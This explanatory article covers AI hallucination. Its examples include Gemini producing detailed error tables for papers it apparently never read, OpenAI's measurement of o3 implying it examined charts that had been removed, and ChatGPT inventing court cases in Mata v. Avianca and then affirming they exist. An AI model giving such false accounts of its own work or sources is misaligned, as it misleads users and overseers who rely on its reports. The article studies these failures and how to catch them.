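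The cited page may contain invented claims. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that four popular AI search engines cited AI-generated pages. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) reports an audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos in which a detector labelled about 16% of 19,154 cited pages as AI-generated, though such detectors make mistakes. If a model invents a botanist's place of death and someone publishes the answer, a search engine could later cite that page. A test of citation accuracy would then count the claim as supported.

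### Reports on missing text and images

Users can also give a model the documents they want it to use. *When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro could find errors that researchers had planted in academic papers. Each paper had a misspelling, a claim with its meaning reversed, and an absurd phrase, such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain". They gave Gemini the papers' web addresses and asked it to list the errors.

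| Papers given at a time | Papers in total | Planted errors | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| 3 or 7 | 10 | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| 8 | 48 | 144 | 4 (2.8%) |

In the last group, Gemini returned complete tables of findings anyway. The tables included "telepathic squirrel" and "quantum-powered toaster", which occur in none of the papers, and gave page numbers, the supposed original wording and an explanation for each. The invented phrases were similar in style to the planted ones. For example, Gemini reported "disco dance" in a paper that contained "volcano dance". Nothing in the format distinguished these findings from real ones, as with the invented court cases that some lawyers have cited.

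Gemini found 15 of the 21 errors in the batch of seven papers and almost none in the batches of eight. Parekh and colleagues present this as a failure under a heavy workload, but one extra paper is unlikely to make such a difference. Gemini may instead have failed to open the web addresses and written its reports without the text. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule this out, and they ran the test only once, on the free version of one model.

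These inventions are easy to catch, whatever their cause. Each finding includes words supposedly taken from a particular document, so a program can search the document for them. The same check works for any summary if the user asks for exact quotations, although a genuine quotation may not support the conclusion the model draws from it.

OpenAI tested its models on CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, with all the images removed. It classified a response as deceptive if it misrepresented what the model did or reasoned, such as by implying that the model had examined a chart. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o3 gave deceptive responses 87% of the time, compared with 9% for gpt-5-thinking. When OpenAI disabled the models' web browsing tools or made them return errors, the rates were 61% for o3 and 11% for gpt-5-thinking.

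Much of this improvement probably comes from targeted training. OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks with missing inputs and broken tools, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The gain was smaller on AbstentionBench, a broader set of questions that are unanswerable or lack necessary information. Gpt-5-thinking abstained in 53% of the cases where it should have, and o3 in 44%. A model that has learnt to report a missing chart may still invent an answer to a question that has none. Developers can catch missing files without relying on the model, by using an ordinary program to check that a document has loaded before the model answers.

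## Invented court cases and what readers notice

A program could have caught Gemini's invented findings by searching the papers for the words it quoted. Invented court decisions are about as easy to catch, because lawyers cite real ones by volume and page number. Nevertheless, in March 2023 two New York lawyers filed a document that relied on at least six decisions ChatGPT had made up, and they stood by those decisions until late May.

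### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had missed the two-year deadline set by the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the two-year period. Judge P. Kevin Castel describes what happened next in *Mata v. Avianca*, the opinion in which he penalised the lawyers.

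Schwartz usually worked in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT from the press and his family, and assumed it was "like a super search engine". He first asked it to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing. ChatGPT replied in general terms and cited no cases. He then asked for case law, for specific holdings and for "more cases", and ChatGPT invented them. Each request assumed that such decisions existed, much like the false-premise questions that Apple's small model usually answered.

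One of the inventions was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 decision of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. Many of its details were real but belonged somewhere else:

| In the invented decision | In the real records |
|---|---|
| Judges Jordan, Rosenbaum and Higginbotham of the Eleventh Circuit | All three are real judges, but Higginbotham sits on the Fifth Circuit |
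| Docket number 18-13694 | *Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General* |
| Published at 925 F.3d 1339 | *J.D. v. Azar*, from another appeals court |
| Cites *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, 516 F.3d 1237 (2008) | A Supreme Court decision with that name is at 516 U.S. 217 (1996) |
| Cites *In re BDC 56*, 330 B.R. 466 (2005) | An appeals court decision with that name is at 330 F.3d 111 (2003) |

In the last two rows, the invented citation has the same volume number as the real one (516 in one row and 330 in the other), which is unlikely to be a coincidence. ChatGPT had probably learnt the names and volume numbers, then filled in a different series of law reports, page, court and year. GPT-3.5's answers about the earl's wife mixed recalled and invented details in a similar way.

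Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca had read it for flow and grammar but hadn't looked up any of the cases. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers replied that they couldn't find most of the cases, and listed seven that were missing. The court also searched and couldn't find them, and in April it ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions. He filed copies or excerpts of eight. ChatGPT had generated the excerpts for the six invented cases.

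Schwartz had already looked for *Varghese* himself and failed to find it, but he didn't take this as a sign that the case was invented. "I just never thought it could be made up," he told the court. He testified that he thought the decision might be unpublished or hard to access.

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real and whether the other cases were fake. It replied that *Varghese* "does indeed exist" and that he could find the cases on the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. In May he swore that ChatGPT had assured him its content was reliable, but in June he claimed that he had already suspected the case was fake and that the answer confirmed his suspicion. Castel counted the conflicting accounts as evidence of bad faith.

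An indirect question might have revealed more, as it did when Agrawal and colleagues asked ChatGPT who had written the papers it invented. Schwartz could have asked in several new conversations what had happened to the plaintiff in *Varghese* and compared the answers. But he needed this test less than someone asking about an obscure botanist would, because he had searched an official record of court decisions.

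Castel wrote that there is nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool. He noted that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem soon after Avianca's reply. On 22 June 2023 he ordered the two lawyers and their firm to jointly pay a $5,000 penalty. They also had to write to Mata and to every judge credited with writing an invented decision. Castel didn't require an apology, because he thought a forced one would be insincere.

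### Why citations persuade

The reference "925 F.3d 1339" means page 1339 in volume 925 of the third series of the *Federal Reporter*. A person who gives such a reference has normally seen the decision, so readers reasonably take the detail as a sign that someone looked it up. A model can produce the same detail from the pattern of other citations, just as it can produce the name of a town when asked where someone died. Schwartz said he had been convinced by the case captions, judges from the right places, detailed facts and legal analysis that sounded authentic.

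A careful reading would have weakened that impression. *Varghese* begins as a claim over one man's death and turns into another man's complaint that an airline refused to board him because the flight was overbooked. It also changes the type of bankruptcy without explanation and stops without a conclusion. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Another invented case, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, confuses the District of Columbia with the state of Washington and cites itself as a precedent.

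A citation's precision makes it both persuasive and easy to check. Anyone can look up page 1339 of volume 925, and many decisions can be looked up on free websites. "She died in Stockholm" is harder to check because it comes with no reference. The reader has to work out which obituary or register might record the death, and may find none even if the answer is true.

Looking up a citation shows only that a decision exists. The invented opinion *Varghese* cited several real decisions that didn't support its argument, including one about penalties for lawyers' misconduct.

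Legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering have the same weakness. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that put the tools' hallucination rates at 17% to 33%. It also mentions a change to court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate.

People can repeat invented cases by accident. The lawyers who defended Schwartz's firm included three of the fake cases in the table of authorities in their own brief, though they soon noticed and corrected it. Castel attached the text of *Varghese* to his opinion as an appendix, so a search for the name may well find it in a genuine court document. Looking up the cited volume and page is safer than searching for the name.

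### Charlotin's database

In 2023 Simon Willison suspected that the story would "inoculate" many lawyers against making the same mistake. He called that assumption naive in his 2025 blog post *AI Hallucination Cases*, which is about a database of the same name. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains the database.

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers decisions in which a court or tribunal discusses the use of AI in more than a passing remark and finds, or at least implies, that a party relied on hallucinated material. An accusation by the other side isn't enough. Charlotin acknowledges some exceptions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, and describes these as judgement calls. Readers can send him cases he has missed.

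Each entry lists the kinds of error. For *Mata*, Charlotin counts ten items of fabricated case law, one false quotation and seven misrepresented decisions. The database includes people who represent themselves, although Willison described it as a list of lawyers. Three of the four entries dated shortly before *Mata* involve such people. The fourth involves a Brazilian lawyer whom an electoral court fined in April 2023 for filing a submission that included a fable he had written with ChatGPT.

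The latest count comes from a blog post by the company Vaquill, which found 2,184 cases listed on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them (68%) in the United States. The earlier counts below come from Charlotin's own page and from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025).

| Date | Cases listed | New cases per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
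| 9 June 2025 | 149 | – |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The database grew faster in early 2026 than in late 2025, then kept growing at about the same pace. These figures depend on how often people file invented material, how often courts notice it, and how quickly Charlotin learns of the decisions. They don't measure what share of all filings contains invented cases.

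eDiscovery Today argues that better detection can't explain the growth in 2025, because otherwise people would also have found many older cases. That is only partly convincing. If a judge in 2024 overlooked an invented citation, there is no decision about it for anyone to find later.

The best available breakdown by type of error is older and comes from one person's analysis. In *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, Burton examined 342 American cases from June 2023 to October 2025 and found invented cases or citations in 91% of them. In most, the court inferred that the party had used AI, so a few of the errors may be human. Anyone who looks up an invented case can see that it doesn't exist, whereas a judge has to read a real decision to notice that it doesn't support the argument. The high share therefore doesn't mean that models invent cases more often than they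 misdescribe real ones.

### The Future of Truth

Quotations persuade in a similar way, because readers take quotation marks to mean that someone copied the words. In May 2026 the filmmaker and author Steven Rosenbaum published *The Future of Truth: How AI Reshapes Reality*. Five days later, *The New York Times* asked him about several quotations that looked false or misattributed. He confirmed the next evening that they were AI hallucinations. The book's acknowledgements disclosed that he had used ChatGPT and Claude during his research.

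Rosenbaum's book got quotations wrong in different ways. The journalist Kara Swisher objected to the tone of a quotation attributed to her, and the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said that hers misrepresented her views. The book attributed a remark by Meredith Broussard, who writes about technology, to one of her own books, but she made it in a radio interview. Several words in a quotation from the philosopher Lee McIntyre were invented, though he said that it didn't misrepresent what he thought. Even a reader who knew his work might not have noticed anything wrong.

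Rosenbaum says he marked in his notes which information came from AI and sent those claims to a fact-checker. Kyle Orland of *Ars Technica* pointed out that fact-checkers usually assume an author has copied direct quotations word for word. A checker who assumes this might confirm that Swisher is a journalist with opinions about technology without looking for the quoted sentence. *Wired*'s editors said they had verified every quotation in the excerpt they had published from the book.

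Sometimes only the person concerned is likely to notice an invention. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise a paper he had co-written about poetry workshops with two community groups. The summary included a claim that poetry improves memory by 27%, but the study was qualitative and had nothing to do with memory. Illingworth thinks that a figure like 27% makes a sentence feel checked, and says he could not have spotted the error from the summary alone if someone else had written the paper.

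### Readers' confidence and the model's

Stories like these show that readers can miss an invented detail, but not how well readers usually spot one. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured this with 301 American participants in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. The paper was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025).

The researchers had GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answer multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answer short trivia questions. They measured the model's confidence in each answer from its token probabilities, using P(True) for the trivia questions. They then had the model explain each answer. Each participant read 40 explanations, without seeing the model's confidence, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

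In the first experiment, 122 participants read the explanations as the models had written them. The AUROC shows how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones:

| Model | Questions | Model's confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | Trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The readers did only slightly better than chance. The models' probabilities contained information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations did not convey most of it to the readers.

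Readers also trusted the answers too much overall. To measure this, the researchers sorted the estimates into groups $B_1, B_2, \dots$ by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of estimates, $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is the average confidence in group $B_m$, and $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of answers in that group that were right. If readers were 90% confident in half the answers and 60% of those were right, and 50% confident in the other half and 40% of those were right, the error would be 0.20. With GPT-3.5, the readers' error was about 0.29.

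The AUROC was nearly the same for people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic (0.600) as for people who didn't (0.579), and the difference could easily be chance. Knowing something about a subject may not help with a particular question, and participants rated their own knowledge rather than being tested on it.

Part of the overconfidence comes from the study's design. The researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were right, and participants had no particular reason to expect so many errors. This affects the calibration error much more than the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the ratings. The models are also old, and current ones would get far more of these questions right.

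Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why the explanations didn't reflect the models' uncertainty. People tend to prefer long, detailed answers, so post-training on their preferences may make explanations too convincing. And once a model has written an answer, the text it generates next tends to support that answer.

### Wording and length

In the second experiment, 179 other participants read explanations that the researchers had varied in expressed confidence and length. Each explanation began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Some were long, some were short, and some contained only that phrase and the answer. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest had 9.

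The phrases strongly affected readers' confidence in all three groups of participants. Readers were least confident after "I am not sure" and most confident after "I am sure". They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than none. But the extra text didn't help them recognise errors. Their AUROC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest answers, with no evidence of a real difference.

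Long answers can also contain more errors. The Decoder reports that in the HalluHard tests, models that reasoned more wrote longer answers with more claims, which gave them more chances to make mistakes. Yet readers may trust a paragraph about a botanist's last years in Stockholm more than the city's name alone, even though each added detail could be wrong.

Steyvers and colleagues then examined what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence $p$. They set two thresholds, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. Answers with $p \le \theta_1$ would come with "I am not sure", those above $\theta_2$ with "I am sure", and the rest with "I am somewhat sure". They reused data from the second experiment, keeping only the estimates for which the wording happened to follow this rule.

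For those estimates, the readers' calibration error was much lower than with the original explanations, and their AUROC was higher for all three models. The gap between readers and models narrowed but remained. The rule also can't flag errors the model is highly certain about, such as the Houdini legend, because they would come with "I am sure".

### What doubt costs

Expressed uncertainty almost certainly lowers trust in right answers too. In the second experiment, the researchers assigned the phrases without regard to whether the answer was correct, so "I am not sure" often introduced a right answer. They don't report how far confidence in those answers fell, but the overall drop was very consistent.

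Telling a model to say that it is unsure can also lead it to invent a reason to doubt a correct answer. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 had correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together have the same velocity. When told to say that it wasn't sure, it added that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence reduces the harm but doesn't remove it. Suppose an assistant gives 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, and adds "I am not sure" to 30 of the wrong ones and 15 of the right ones. This signal has an AUROC of 0.75, about the same as GPT-3.5's confidence in the study. A reader who ignores every answer with a warning avoids 30 errors but loses 15 right answers. Of the 55 answers left, 82% are right, compared with 60% before. A reader who instead looks up the 45 answers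 with warnings can keep all the right ones, but has to do 45 searches.

In the study, wording that matched the model's confidence helped participants judge when to doubt an answer. It didn't make their own answers more accurate, because they didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Participants with multiple-choice questions also gave their own answer after reading the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time and were about as accurate as it was, at 51% against 52% for GPT-3.5. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

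### Friendly chatbots and checking

A chatbot's manner also affects trust. In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) reports on an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. The more conversational the chatbot was, the more likely people were to trust it, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Liao and Sundar's explanation is that people commonly believe machines lack human intuition and judgement, and that conversation weakened this belief and some of the useful suspicion that came with it. A verification website they built for the study helped make users more sceptical.

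In an online experiment reported in *Can you imagine?*, Bernhard, Brendel and Lichtenberg (2025) found that hallucinations reduced customers' satisfaction less when the chatbot seemed human. They therefore recommend that companies use humanlike chatbots. But satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a customer was well served, because someone who forgives an error or doesn't notice it may still act on it.

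Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors*, point out that research often confuses suspecting that an answer is wrong, checking it, and relying on it. Steyvers and colleagues mainly measured suspicion, and they told participants in the trivia experiments not to look anything up. Schwartz checked *Varghese* but relied on it even though the check had failed. LoDuca relied on it without checking. A warning might have helped LoDuca, but Schwartz's failed check was already stronger evidence than any warning.

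Illingworth's remedy is to ask for the original source every time, which he says takes about two minutes. The reader then has to open the source and find the claim in it. ChatGPT's newspaper citations for Percy Ludgate looked complete, and only checking the newspaper itself showed that the articles didn't exist.
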